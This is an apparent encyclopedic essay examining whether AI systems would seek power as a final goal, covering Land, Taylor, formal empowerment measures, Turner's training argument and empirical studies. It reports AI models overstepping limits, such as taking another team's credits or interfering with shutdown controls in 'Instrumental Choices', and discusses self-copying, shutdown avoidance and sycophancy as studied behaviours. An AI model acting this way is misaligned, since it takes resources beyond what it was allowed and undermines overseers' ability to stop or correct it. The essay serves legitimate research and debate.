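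Le's reason seems to be that living things sometimes sacrifice themselves to create something new. He draws on two early psychoanalysts, Lou Salomé and Sabina Spielrein, whose examples include cells that destroy themselves by merging into a new organism and mothers who put their children first. Following them, he separates an AI's drives to preserve itself from its drives to create, and prioritizes the creative ones. He expects a superior being to accept its own destruction if something more inventive could replace it. However, a mother who risks her life for her child shows only that she values something, most obviously the child, more than survival.

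The prediction about sacrifice also fits badly with the argument from means. Suppose an AI system runs a cancer laboratory and could give all its computers to a more capable system that cares only about astronomy. If the first system needs power to achieve its ends, it has a motive to keep the computers, because the other system won't use them to cure cancer. It would gladly give them up only if it wanted there to be more power in the world, no matter who had it. An agent's need for means to its own ends can't explain that desire.

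### A condition of willing anything

Le's best reply is that nothing can will any end without power, whereas people can reach some places without fuel, on foot. He calls power the condition of possibility for willing, and he quotes a note in which Nietzsche writes that "to will at all is in effect to intend to become stronger". If Nietzsche were right, willing something would partly consist in aiming at power, and Le would have a version of the power thesis that covered machines.

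But a condition of an activity need not be one of its aims, as Huddleston's example of energy shows. An agent that wills something also already has whatever power willing requires, so this condition gives it no motive to get more. More power might help it succeed, but that is instrumental convergence, and the same exceptions apply.

Nietzsche's note does mention growth, but it is hard to believe that everything anyone wills aims at more power. A woman who wills to hand the family firm to her daughter and retire to a cottage intends to have less power afterwards. Someone could insist that she is after a subtler kind of power, but they would need evidence besides the theory itself.

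The note comes from *The Will to Power*, a selection from notebooks that Nietzsche never published, so it is uncertain whether he would have stood by everything in it. That uncertainty affects whether we can attribute the view to him, but not whether the view is true.

Le also claims that a sufficiently advanced intelligence would recognise power as the only end worthy of it. This is a claim about what the system has reason to want. If a paperclip-making AI needed this insight to change its goal, then it didn't already want power for its own sake, so not every agent wants power above all. Le could reply that the AI wanted power all along without realising it, much as psychoanalysts say that people have unconscious desires, but he would then need evidence of the hidden desire. The AI's use of power to make paperclips wouldn't be enough, because it would use power that way even if it only wanted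 paperclips.

He also suggests that every true end begins as a means, and his examples include travel and learning. Means do sometimes become ends for people. Someone who takes up running to lose weight may come to love running, but she may never come to love buying the shoes she needs for it. To predict that an AI would come to love power, we would need to know which means turn into ends for that system, and why.

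Le's doctoral thesis, *Artificial Will* (2024), is more cautious. It raises the possibility that an AI has more fundamental drives that override the goals Bostrom and Negarestani expect it to pursue. This is much easier to defend than the claim that every intelligence wants power, since the orthogonality thesis already allows for an AI whose final goal is power.

### Where ends come from

The philosopher Nick Land goes further than Bostrom by denying that the goals on Omohundro's list are merely instrumental. Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys* quotes Land's central claim, from one of his blog posts, that these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". Land argues that nature has never produced a final goal except by exaggerating an instrumental one.

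Pollack grants that this may be true. On a purely naturalistic view, people value love, loyalty and justice because doing so helped their ancestors spread their genes. Even so, Land's conclusion doesn't follow. A couple who adopt a baby may love it for its own sake, although the adoption does nothing to spread their genes. Their love is a final goal whatever its origin, and it isn't on Omohundro's list. So if final goals arise as exaggerations of instrumental ones, a great many of them still have little to do with power.

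Pollack's own reply is about what people should do. He argues that if nothing beyond nature gives anyone a purpose, he is free to choose his goals, and he can choose the health and happiness of human societies over the growth of intelligence. This is a fair answer to someone who tells him he ought to want more intelligence, but it doesn't show what a machine would want.

In another post, on what he calls the will-to-think, Land adapts a thought experiment about Gandhi. In the original, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. In Land's version, the pill would make him far more intelligent but might also change his values in ways he can't foresee. Land thinks refusing it would mean trusting something else over intelligence as a guide to doing the right thing, which he considers self-defeating.

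Gandhi has other choices. He could look for a pill that was less likely to change his values, or think harder about what he values before deciding. And if he took the pill in the hope that a cleverer Gandhi would do more for peace, he would want intelligence only as a means. Land ends with nearly the same inference as Le, that greater intelligence is what we really want because it is the way to everything else we want. The driver who wants fuel only to get somewhere is a counterexample to this too.

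### The argument from selection

Land's better argument is that systems that improve their own intelligence will outcompete those that don't. This is a claim about which agents will become common, not about what makes something an agent. Plants in a desert can cope with drought because those that couldn't died out, but coping with drought isn't part of what makes something a plant. Similarly, if AI systems that wanted power drove out all the others, people would have to deal with power-seeking machines even though the power thesis was false.

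*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 forum essay influenced by Land, defends this argument. It accepts that an AI could want only paperclips and that intelligence need not make an AI kind, but argues that a system would be unlikely to keep such a simple goal while reflecting on itself, improving itself and competing with others. To keep it, the system would have to work out what counts as a paperclip whenever its understanding of physics changed, resist changes that would make its motives more adaptable, and hold off rivals that didn't have to do either.

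Another forum essay, *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, compares giving an AI an initial goal to balancing a pencil on its point. The pencil may stay up for a long time, but eventually a slight disturbance will knock it over, and it won't right itself. The essay argues that an AI that didn't waste effort on paperclips would become better at existing than AIs that did, and would eventually displace them.

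A small waste of effort can have a large effect over time. Suppose two AI systems run factories on an uninhabited planet. One wants as many factories as possible and uses everything it produces to build more, so it grows by 10% a month. The other wants statues and uses 5% of its output to carve them, so it grows by only 9.5% a month. If they start at the same size, the first will be about 1.6 times as large as the second after 100 months and about 95 times as large after 1,000.

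But the system that wants statues could build only factories at first and leave the carving until later. It would then grow as fast as its rival and end up with many more statues than if it had carved from the start. Selection would then remove impatient systems, but not patient ones that wanted something other than growth.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* gives an example which suggests that wanting factories for their own sake would not make a system better at building them. If an alien credibly offered people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip, they would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of paperclips, and they would not need to love paperclips to do it. In the same way, a system could be very good at gaining power without wanting it for its own sake.

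*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that a paperclip-making AI could do science and hoard computing power "for now", but argues that selection also tests whether a system's motives hold up as it reflects and its picture of the world changes. This is a reasonable point, but it matters how much keeping the original goal slows the system's growth. Suppose remembering a goal of making statues reduced a system's monthly growth rate from 10% to 9.99%. A rival still growing at 10% would be only about 10% larger after 1,000 months. The system might avoid even that slowdown by storing a description of a statue and working out how to apply it after the competition ended.

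The rival, a system that wanted to be as intelligent as possible, would have similar difficulties. "Factory" and "intelligence" are no more terms of fundamental physics than "statue" is, so each time its theories changed, the rival would have to decide what counted as intelligence, just as the other system would have to decide what counted as a statue.

A system that wanted intelligence for its own sake could also fall behind, because it might keep studying a problem after the answer had stopped being useful. A commenter on *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* points out that ants are enormously successful without being very clever, and suggests that huge numbers of simple programs that copied themselves quickly might outcompete intelligent ones. One answer is that ants aren't competing with people for control of the future, and people could change the ants' environment faster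 than the ants could adapt. But people can't copy themselves in seconds, so this doesn't show that the simple programs would lose.

Selection would work even more strongly against an agent that aimed at power in the sense of overcoming resistance. Such an agent might choose a difficult site for a new factory over an easy one, and it would grow more slowly as a result.

### What selection would need

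Selection could fill the world with systems that want power for its own sake only if many systems had different final goals and their copies or successors inherited those goals. Differences in how fast the systems grew would have to come from their goals, not only from their skill or patience. The competition would also have to last long enough for these differences to matter.

Any of these conditions could fail. If a company ran a million copies of the same model, there might be plenty of competition but hardly any variation in final goals. People might also do much of the selecting. Dog breeders have often preferred tame animals, and customers might prefer AI systems that stay within limits, though they might end up with systems that only seem to.

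The competition might also end early, which *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* treats as the strongest objection. A system with a stupid goal might have to win only once, and could then prevent any rival from challenging it. The essay replies that staying in control would still take great intelligence, because the winner would have to repair itself, watch for new threats and police its own descendants. But a system that wanted statues would use its intelligence in all these ways to protect its statues, so the reply doesn't show that the winner would come to want intelligence for its own sake.

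Selection can make something powerful even if it has no goals, as when bindweed takes over a garden. *From apocalyptic dystopia to banal reality* (2026), an article in *Thesis Eleven*, uses "power-seeking" in a sense that could cover such cases. It follows the sociologist Bruno Latour, who treated objects as participants in social life, and argues that non-human things can seek power. Its main example is today's chatbots, which collect personal information on an industrial scale. This may be a useful way to study how technologies gain influence, but a chatbot that seeks power in this sense need not have power as a final goal, or any goal of its own.

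If a system did have goals of its own, it would matter whether it wanted power for its own sake or as a means, even if selection didn't favour either motive. During the race between the factory systems, the one that wanted statues would be just as dangerous to anyone in its way as the one that wanted factories. But the two might respond differently to an offer of peace. The system that wanted statues could accept a permanent limit on its territory if it still had enough safe ground for carving. The other would accept the limit only if it expected to end up with more factories that way than by fighting on.

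### Do goals change as intelligence grows?

A system might lose its original goal just by learning more. Jessica Taylor, in *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), thinks greater intelligence tends to change what an agent values, but she doesn't think it would make every agent value the same thing. She developed this view after reviewing a collection of Land's blog posts.

Taylor rejects two opposite positions: a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, and the diagonality thesis, which is her name for her formulation of Land's position. Arbital states the strong orthogonality thesis as the claim that making an intelligent agent with a given goal involves no extra difficulty beyond computing how to achieve that goal. The diagonality thesis holds that final goals tend to converge to a single point as intelligence increases. The names come from a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the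 other. Taylor thinks the relation between the two is oblique, somewhere between a right angle and a diagonal.

Taylor expects very intelligent agents to avoid preferences that others could exploit, so becoming more intelligent would change some of their preferences. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny each time to swap a drink for one they prefer. A trader could keep offering them swaps until they ran out of money. But an agent could consistently rank the drinks in any order, and could consistently prefer statues to factories or factories to statues. Taylor's main objection to the diagonality thesis is that ideal rationality leaves such choices open.

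She also argues that agents express their goals in terms of what they think exists, which changes as they learn. Suppose an eighteenth-century doctor had built a machine to keep his patients' four humours in balance. After studying modern medicine, the machine would discover that the humours don't exist and would have to reinterpret its goal. It might decide to keep the patients healthy, or to keep the levels of certain fluids steady, but the discovery wouldn't give it any special reason to choose power.

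A third argument is that beliefs and values are hard to separate. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 20% chance of rain. Carrying an umbrella is worth 10 to her if it rains and −2 if it doesn't, so its expected value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.4. Ben thinks the odds of rain are twice as high, which makes the chance 1/3, but he cares half as much about what happens in the rain, so his expected value is 1/3 × 5 − 2/3 × 2, or about 0.33. Both take an umbrella, and they would make the same choice in other cases too, because Ben's higher odds and lower stakes cancel out. Taylor concludes that an agent's behaviour is compatible with more than one combination of beliefs and values.

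It can be hard to tell whether an AI system seeks power for its own sake. A system that stockpiles computers might value them in themselves, or it might believe it will need them later. If evidence could change that belief, an observer could provide the evidence and see whether the stockpiling stopped. But if no evidence could change the belief, the system would behave much as if having computers were a final goal.

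Taylor guesses, very roughly, that intelligence and values are about three degrees away from being fully diagonal, which would put her close to Land. But she adds that it is unclear what the number measures, so we can't use it to work out how much a system's final goals would vary or whether they would include power. Her arguments are better evidence that goals change than that they change in the direction Land expects.

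In a comment on Taylor's essay, Wei Dai argues that aligning AI with human values is as important as ever if superintelligent systems don't all end up with the same values. If Land were right about where such systems were heading, the goals designers gave them would make little difference in the long run. Taylor thinks designers could still affect where the systems ended up, but she compares this to steering a boat in a current, where the course has to allow for the current.

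## What do formal measures of empowerment show?

Someone could build a system that wants power for its own sake, even if intelligence doesn't lead every system to want it. Researchers have already built small simulated agents whose only goal is to have plenty of options, or to keep using them.

The best-known measure of an agent's options is empowerment, which the computer scientists Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in *Empowerment* in 2005. They wanted one quantity that could guide any creature or machine, and they summarize the principle behind it as "everything else being equal, keep your options open". A bacterium benefits from seeking sugar, a chimpanzee from seeking status and a person from seeking money, because each can do more afterwards. Good players of the board game Othello likewise try to keep as many legal moves open as they can.

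### How empowerment works

The measure treats an agent's actions as messages that it sends to its own sensors. It asks how much information could get through:

empowerment = the maximum, over all p(a), of I(A; S)

Here A is a sequence of n actions, S is what the agent's sensor reads after the last of them, and p(a) is a probability distribution over the possible sequences. I(A; S) is the mutual information between A and S, which is the average amount by which learning one reduces your uncertainty about the other. The unit is the bit, which is the amount you learn from seeing how a fair coin landed.

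Suppose you toss a coin to decide whether to turn a lamp on or off, and a friend in the next room can see only the lamp. If the switch works, she can tell your choice from the lamp, so the mutual information is one bit. If the switch is broken, it is zero. If the lamp has an 11% chance of doing the opposite of what you chose, the mutual information is about half a bit.

Empowerment depends on what an agent could do, whatever it actually does. If you always left the lamp off, your friend would learn nothing about your choice from looking at it, even with a perfect switch. But you could still have turned it on, so the formula takes the maximum over every way of choosing actions.

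In a world without randomness, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach and tell apart. For example, an agent on a grid might sense its position and, at each step, either move one cell in any of four directions or stay where it is.

| | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Open space | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 13 cells, 3.70 bits |
| Corner | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 6 cells, 2.58 bits |

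Two steps allow 25 sequences of actions, but going left and then right ends in the same cell as staying put twice, so in open space the agent can end up in only 13 different cells. An agent that maximized empowerment would leave the corner, where fewer cells are within reach.

Looking further ahead doesn't always make the measure more useful. In *Empowerment*, an introduction to the subject, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) consider an agent that plans 100 steps ahead in a maze of 100 squares. It can reach any square from any other, so its empowerment is the same everywhere and gives it no reason to prefer one square to another. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after gods who had to take on limited forms before they could deal meaningfully with humans. An agent with complete power over a small world would therefore have no use for more power there, though it might if its world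 grew.

### A box in the way

An experiment in a second paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, makes it fairly clear which kind of power empowerment measures. An agent on an open grid can reach 61 cells in five steps, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits. Adding a box that the agent couldn't move lowered its empowerment to as little as 5.86 bits near the box, because the box blocked some of its paths. When the agent could push the box and sense the box's position, its empowerment near the box rose to as much as 7.79 bits.

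The immovable box offers the most resistance, but it lowers empowerment. The movable box raises empowerment because the agent can bring about more arrangements of itself and the box, and this would be true however easy the box was to push. So empowerment measures power as capacity, regardless of how much resistance the agent overcomes. An agent that stood still forever in an empty room would overcome nothing, but it would have as much empowerment as one that ran around the room. Empowerment doesn't measure dominance either, because the formula doesn't include any goal for the agent to impose.

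Turner and colleagues' POWER also measures capacity, but it averages how well an agent could do over a range of goals, while empowerment needs no goals. They argue that empowerment can therefore miss some kinds of control. Suppose one restaurant always serves cake after soup and fruit after salad, while another lets you have either dessert with either first course. In each, you can bring about two first courses and two desserts, so your empowerment is one bit whether you look one course ahead or two. But you have more control over your meal in the second restaurant, and POWER would reflect this because some people want soup followed by fruit. Empowerment can reflect it too if it covers the whole sequence of states instead of only the last one, as it does in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026). You would then have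 two bits in the second restaurant and one in the first.

### Agents that want options

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, compared agents that maximise empowerment with agents that follow what they call the maximum occupancy principle. An agent that follows this principle tries to make its future as varied as possible. It maximises the expected value of this sum over all future time steps t:

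Σ γᵗ [α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ)]

The first term, H(A | sₜ), is the uncertainty about what the agent will do next, which is greatest when it chooses evenly among many actions. The second, H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ), is the uncertainty about what will happen after it acts. The weights α and β set how much each term counts, and γ makes later steps count for less. A dead agent can do only one thing, so death adds nothing to the sum. The agent therefore has a motive to survive, even though no one gave it that goal.

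Empowerment falls when an agent can't predict the results of its actions, whereas a positive β makes unpredictable results attractive. In one experiment, agents in one of the rooms moved at random whatever they tried to do. Agents with a higher β spent more time there, though more far-sighted agents spent less, because they couldn't count on getting food. An agent that likes such a room wants variety, which is different from wanting power. In several of the other experiments, β was zero, so only the agent's own actions counted.

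The main experiment used four rooms with a little food in a corner of each. Every step used energy, and an agent that ran out of energy died. The occupancy agent stored up energy, explored all four rooms, and went straight to the food when its energy was running low. An agent that sought only food spent most of its time near one food source, and an agent that moved at random died before it had explored much. The empowerment agent went back and forth between the food and the middle of a room, from which it could reach the most places.

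In another experiment, the agents controlled a cart with a pole balanced on it. The empowerment agent kept the pole nearly upright, where small pushes make the most difference. The occupancy agent swung the pole from side to side.

The comparison may be a little unfair to empowerment, since the empowerment agents looked only five steps ahead in the rooms and three with the pole, while the occupancy agents considered their whole discounted future. But some of the difference would probably remain with a longer horizon, because empowerment rewards an agent for being where it could do many things, while occupancy rewards it for doing them.

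The occupancy agent therefore has something like a drive in Katsafanas's sense. It aims at activity, and no meal or room ends that activity. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas (2026) found a similar pattern in agents that couldn't observe their whole environment. They switched between seeking food and exploring, depending on their energy and their beliefs about their surroundings.

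However, the occupancy agent's drive didn't make it want resistance. In a further experiment by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, the agent was a mouse that had to get past a cat to reach its food. It often teased the cat, led it around an obstacle, and then ran for the food. It went around the obstacle in each direction about equally often, whereas a mouse rewarded only for staying alive went clockwise about 90% of the time. The cat only took options away from the first mouse, so that mouse could have done at least as well by its own standard without the cat, though someone watching might think it enjoyed the challenge.

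### Does intelligence come from keeping options open?

In *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013), the physicist Alex Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer propose a force that pushes a system towards states from which a greater variety of futures is possible. When they added this force to simulations of simple physical systems, a particle moved to the centre of its box and a pendulum on a sliding pivot swung up and stayed upright, according to Physics Today's *Simulated entropic force shows behavior analogous to intelligence*. Other simulated systems behaved in ways that resembled tool use and social cooperation.

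They suggest that intelligent behaviour comes from an impulse to take control of the future. Inside Science describes this as the reverse of the usual science-fiction story, in which computers become intelligent and then decide to take over the world. If they were right, nobody would have to add a desire for power to an intelligent machine, because its intelligence would already depend on that desire.

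The physics is doubtful, though. Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argues that the proposed force would be zero in the simplest examples. The variety of a system's possible paths is the sum of the uncertainty that chance adds at each step. In these examples the random disturbances are equally large everywhere, so every starting point leads to an equal variety of paths and nothing pushes the particle towards the centre. The walls don't change this, because the particle bounces off them without losing any possible paths.

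Kappen's argument assumes that time passes in discrete steps. In continuous time the quantity becomes infinite, and the obvious fix is to compare the system with a reference system, which Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify. Kappen accepts that hidden variables might explain the tool use and the cooperation, but not the particle or the pendulum. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, also calls the claim that adaptive behaviour maximises the diversity of future paths "only partially true".

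Even if the physics were right, it wouldn't support the power thesis. The simulations included the force by design, so the results show how a system would behave under such a force, but not that intelligent systems are subject to one. A particle that drifts to the middle of a box also isn't acting. A force that moved both particles and people would be more like the energy that every action uses than like an aim that makes something an action.

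### Whose power counts

A designer who wants a machine to maximise empowerment has to decide which parts of the future the machine should seek to control. In the box experiment, an agent that could push the box but not sense it gained no empowerment from it. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this choice explicit by giving each agent a sensor that picks out those parts. A designer could use such a sensor to make a machine seek control of its own arm but not of the people around it. This wouldn't make people safe from the machine, because controlling them might still help it to control its arm.

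Salge and colleagues report that when several agents each maximise their own empowerment, one can sometimes gain only at another's expense, while in other cases they all end up with a lot of empowerment. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that other agents can lower an agent's empowerment by making the results of its actions harder to predict, and that they do this less if they are submissive or stick to regular habits. A bidding system that aimed at empowerment would therefore favour predictable rivals, while one that aimed to overcome resistance would favour inventive ones.

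The same paper warns that an agent can get stuck playing with one object that has many controllable states, much as people get hooked on computer games. A powerful system might spend all its time in a rich simulated world, but it would still need electricity and would have a motive to stop anyone from unplugging the simulation.

A designer can also make someone else's power the goal. In *AvE* (2020), Du and colleagues trained assistants partly to increase a human's empowerment. A robot that doesn't know which room you are heading for can still help by opening several doors. Exact empowerment takes a lot of computation, so they used a substitute that takes less. They tested it with people who shared control of a simulated machine with an assistant.

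*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes another way to train such an assistant. The algorithm compares two predictions of the future, one that takes the human's action into account and one that doesn't. The assistant earns more reward when the predictions differ more, so it learns to create situations in which the human's choices matter.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models that help people write code. The method uses a model's uncertainty about what comes next to find the points where the programmer has a real decision to make. It then trains the assistant to help the programmer reach those points. For example, an assistant might fill in the routine lines that open a file and then stop, because only the programmer knows what she wants to do with the data.

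Helping one person can harm another. For example, a robot that clears boxes from your path might stack them in your colleague's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studies how assistants affect bystanders, using a fall in a bystander's empowerment as a sign of lost agency. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) tries to deal with such conflicts by having an AI pursue a fair total of power across a whole population and over time. It builds on a measure of power from *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), which depends on how wide a range of possible goals a person could achieve.

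Human empowerment also has problems as a goal for AI. A woman who hands the family firm to her daughter has fewer options afterwards, so an assistant that aimed only to maximize her options might try to stop her. It might also gather power for itself, though only to give her more options.

A machine can therefore have power as its final goal, whether that power is its own or someone else's. But in each of these systems, a designer chose the goal. The agent in the four rooms that wanted only food was just as easy to build, and if it was an agent at all, it didn't aim at power. The experiments support the claim that an agent can want power for its own sake, which the orthogonality thesis already allows, but not the claim that every agent must.

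### Influence without the desire for it

Researchers can also estimate how much influence a system has without giving it any desire for influence. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) does this using records of what language-model agents did. Its measure, effective empowerment, is the mutual information between an agent's actions and what happens later, averaged over the situations the agent encounters. Unlike standard empowerment, this measure isn't maximized over the possible ways of acting, so it reflects how much the agent's actual choices affect the future, not how much influence the agent could have.

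Formal measures of empowerment are meant to estimate an agent's general capability without setting it particular goals. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* reports that effective empowerment correlated closely with how well language models performed their tasks. This is to be expected, since most tasks require an agent to change something.

A high empowerment score is weak evidence about an agent's motives. An agent that reorganises a company's files because its user asked it to might score as highly as one that does it because it likes being in control.

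### The corkscrew

The best reply for a defender of the power thesis starts from Salge and colleagues, who ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would rather own one, even if they had no wine to open. Salge and colleagues suggest that people rely on a general preference for being prepared, rather than comparing all the lives they might lead with and without a corkscrew. They also hypothesise that evolution has produced organisms that behave as if they were maximising their empowerment when they have no specific goal, though they say the evidence is not yet conclusive.

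A defender could extend this to machines. The world is too complicated for any agent to work out which options it will need, so every agent that can cope with a wide range of tasks may need a standing preference for options. This preference would develop along with general ability, so designers would not have to add it. The agent that wanted only food would not be a counterexample, since it could do almost nothing besides get food.

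This argument is much better than one from the nature of action because it gives a reason to expect capable systems to desire power even if their designers never intended it. But it leaves out much of the power thesis. It concerns capacity rather than overcoming resistance, and agents with general ability rather than everything that acts. The mouse and the food-seeker would still be acting without a desire for power.

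It also isn't clear that a capable machine would need the preference. A machine could buy a corkscrew because it had worked out that a guest would probably bring wine. People may rely on a general liking for preparedness partly because they can't work out many things like this. Behaviour that looks like a preference for options may also not come from one. Klyubin and colleagues note that if evolution selected creatures for their empowerment, they would behave as though they maximised it without knowing anything about it.

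A strong preference for options would also interfere with many tasks. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that maximises empowerment won't seek a goal that leaves it with little empowerment. A rescue robot built this way would not crawl into a narrow tunnel, even if its task required it. So any preference for options in a useful machine would have to be weak enough for its other goals to outweigh it.

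If every capable system had a weak preference for having options, that would matter to a forecaster whether or not the preference was part of what made them agents. The defender can still make this point, but she would need evidence that they have it.

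## Can training give an AI system a final goal of power, and do current systems have one?

Designers can build an agent whose goal is to have options, as the empowerment experiments show, but a system might also acquire a goal of power that nobody intended. Alex Turner argued in 2024 that ordinary training could produce such a goal. His argument is about which goals a trained system ends up with, unlike his earlier theorems with colleagues, which are about what optimal agents would do under most goals.

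### Turner's argument

Turner expects people to train AI agents to carry out long tasks with little supervision. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People will configure AI systems to complete tasks autonomously and reliably.
2. This process will reinforce behaviour that completes tasks, and the behaviour will carry over to new situations.
3. Many tasks involve gaining power.
4. The AI will complete these tasks by gaining power.
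5. Training will therefore reinforce, again and again, actions that gain power.
6. There is a decent chance that the circuits training strengthens will favour power for the AI's own sake, and not only for the user's benefit.

Therefore, there is a decent chance that the AI will seek power for itself when it can.

"Power" here means capacity, such as money, computers and access to accounts. Suppose developers train an agent to run machine-learning experiments. Experiments fail less often when the agent reserves plenty of computers, so training rewards it for reserving them. The agent might do this because it has worked out what each experiment needs, or out of a habit of reserving computers whenever it can. The reward is the same either way, so training could strengthen either tendency. The difference might appear only later, when a user asks the agent to alphabetize a guest list and it reserves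 computers the task doesn't need.

In Turner's mild example, an agent buys slightly more computing power than it needs, negotiates too aggressively and moves some of the user's money into its own account. In his serious example, the agent copies itself onto other computers in case something happens to the original. Neither agent needs a long-term scheme. Either might even care about people and believe that each acquisition was for the user's benefit.

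Turner compares this with sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter their users. He hypothesizes that because developers train chatbots to give answers people approve of, and flattery often wins approval, training strengthens a tendency to echo the user's opinions. The comparison makes it more plausible that training can turn a useful tactic into a lasting tendency. But a chatbot might still be flattering people to win approval, so sycophancy is not a clear case of a means becoming a final goal.

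Premise 6 is the hardest to accept. Training could instead strengthen a tendency to get only what the task requires, which would work just as well on the same tasks and better whenever unneeded power caused problems. So the likelihood of premise 6 depends on the tasks. If computers are free during training and reserving too many never causes trouble, nothing discourages the system from seeking more power than it needs. If developers penalise waste, or include many tasks in which gaining power is a mistake, training should more often produce a system that gets only what the task requires.

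Turner's conclusion overlaps with the power thesis, since both imply that some AI systems would seek power for its own sake. But on Turner's account, they would do so because of the tasks their developers chose for training. A system trained on other tasks could be just as much an agent without having this goal, so developers might be able to prevent it by changing the training. Turner's argument also gives no reason to expect that a system would seek out resistance. Training that rewards reliable success would, if anything, teach it to avoid difficulty.

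### Is this just instrumental convergence?

One commenter saw no difference between Turner's worry and the familiar one. The commenter argued that an agent doing many kinds of jobs for a huge number of users should keep some money and computing capacity in reserve, much as people buy insurance, even if it can't say what the reserve is for. In the commenter's view, this is still true if some circuit inside the agent "wants" power, because every agent must at some level stop weighing reasons and act. Similarly, a muscle contracts when the nerve fires, but the movement is still a means to what the person is trying to do.

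Turner replied, in another reader's paraphrase, that the agent as a whole would want power, rather than its circuits, and that this desire wouldn't serve any larger plan. A third reader took the idea to be that an agent that had often succeeded by gaining power would tend to seek it too often, even where it wouldn't help.

The commenter is right that hoarding alone proves little, but these motives do differ. Suppose a man who grew up during a food shortage keeps his larder full. If the tins are insurance, good evidence that the shops will stay open should lead him to buy fewer. If buying them is a habit, he may keep putting extra tins in his basket without thinking, but he won't drive fifty miles for them. If he has come to want a full larder for its own sake, he might well drive the fifty miles.

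Only the last of these is intrinsic power-seeking, the pursuit of power as a final goal. Turner's mild example could be a habit, as he half acknowledges when he likens it to a statistical bias. His serious example requires planning, since copying oneself onto other computers takes many coordinated steps. Reinforcement can plainly produce habits, but the argument needs a further reason to expect that a habit of gaining power would grow into a goal that the system plans for.

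Turner made two predictions that he thought should hold for systems built within about three years. AI agents would be easier to steer towards seeking power than towards other goals, and they would seek power in unfamiliar situations in ways that didn't look like part of a larger plan. The commenter thought both were already true and that any flexible, intelligent agent would behave this way. If so, we can't use the predictions to decide between the two views.

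### Four tests

Better evidence would come from situations in which the two motives lead to different choices.

- **Power that is useless for the task.** Researchers can offer a system power that won't help with its task and see whether it takes it. The system has to know that the power is useless, or it might take it as a precaution.
- **Power at a cost to the task.** A system that knowingly does its task worse in order to gain power must want the power for some other reason. That reason could still be a later task.
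- **Power after the task is done.** A system that wanted power only for the task has no use for more of it afterwards, unless it expects further work.
- **Power across unrelated goals.** Researchers can give the same system many different tasks and see whether it seeks power in all of them. Instrumental convergence predicts this too, so the tasks should include many for which power is no help.

### When the shortcut stops being useful

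The closest thing to the first test is in Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026). *Instrumental Choices* gave ten AI models seven office-like tasks, such as keeping a cloud service running within its budget or finishing an analysis before a computer was due to be switched off. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, which might involve taking another team's credits or interfering with the controls that would end the work. There were eight versions of each task, and every model did each version three times, for 1,680 runs in all.

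The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. When the rules forbade the shortcut but the official procedure worked, the models took it in 4 of 210 runs. When the official procedure couldn't succeed, they took it in 37 of 210. Telling them the task was critically important didn't change the rate.

Two of the versions allowed the shortcut, but it helped with the task in only one of them. The models took it in 17 of 210 runs when it helped and in 1 of 210 when it didn't, a drop of 7.6 percentage points. If the models had wanted credits or continued operation for their own sake, they should have kept taking them when they had permission, even though the task gave them no reason to.

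Two runs suggest the same thing on a smaller scale. In one, GLM-5.1 cut the cloud service's costs by approved means, found it was still 500 credits short, and took 500 credits from another team. An agent that wanted credits for their own sake would have had a motive to take more. In the other, GPT-5.5 faced the same shortfall, reported it, and left the task unfinished.

In a follow-up with the Gemini models, the researchers repeated three of the tasks with the official procedure blocked. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs, but in only 4 of 18 when they had an approved way to report that they were stuck. A reminder of the policy had the same effect. Reporting a problem earns no credits, so an agent that wanted the credits themselves would have little reason to do it.

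However, several of the shortcuts offered very little power, including one that let the model leave itself private notes for later sessions. An agent that wanted power might pass that up and still accept control of a data centre. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also warn that they recorded behaviour, not goals, that their tasks were short and simplified, and that rates this low rest on few cases. They think their results support the idea that usefulness is part of the cause, but not the idea that the models were planning strategically against their users.

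### Does more training mean more power-seeking?

If training tends to strengthen power-seeking, the tendency might grow as training goes on. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, the same 76 tasks at each of 16 saved stages of its later training. The tasks concern things like avoiding shutdown, copying itself and hiding unwanted behaviour. Another AI model judged whether each answer expressed reasoning of this kind.

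After the first of these stages, in which the model learned from example answers, the judge found such reasoning in 25.0% of its answers. The figure rose to 38.2% after training on people's preferences between answers. It reached 46.1% early in the next stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and coding, but had fallen to 11.8% by the end. A larger model in the same family also finished lower, beginning at 35.5% and ending at 22.4%.

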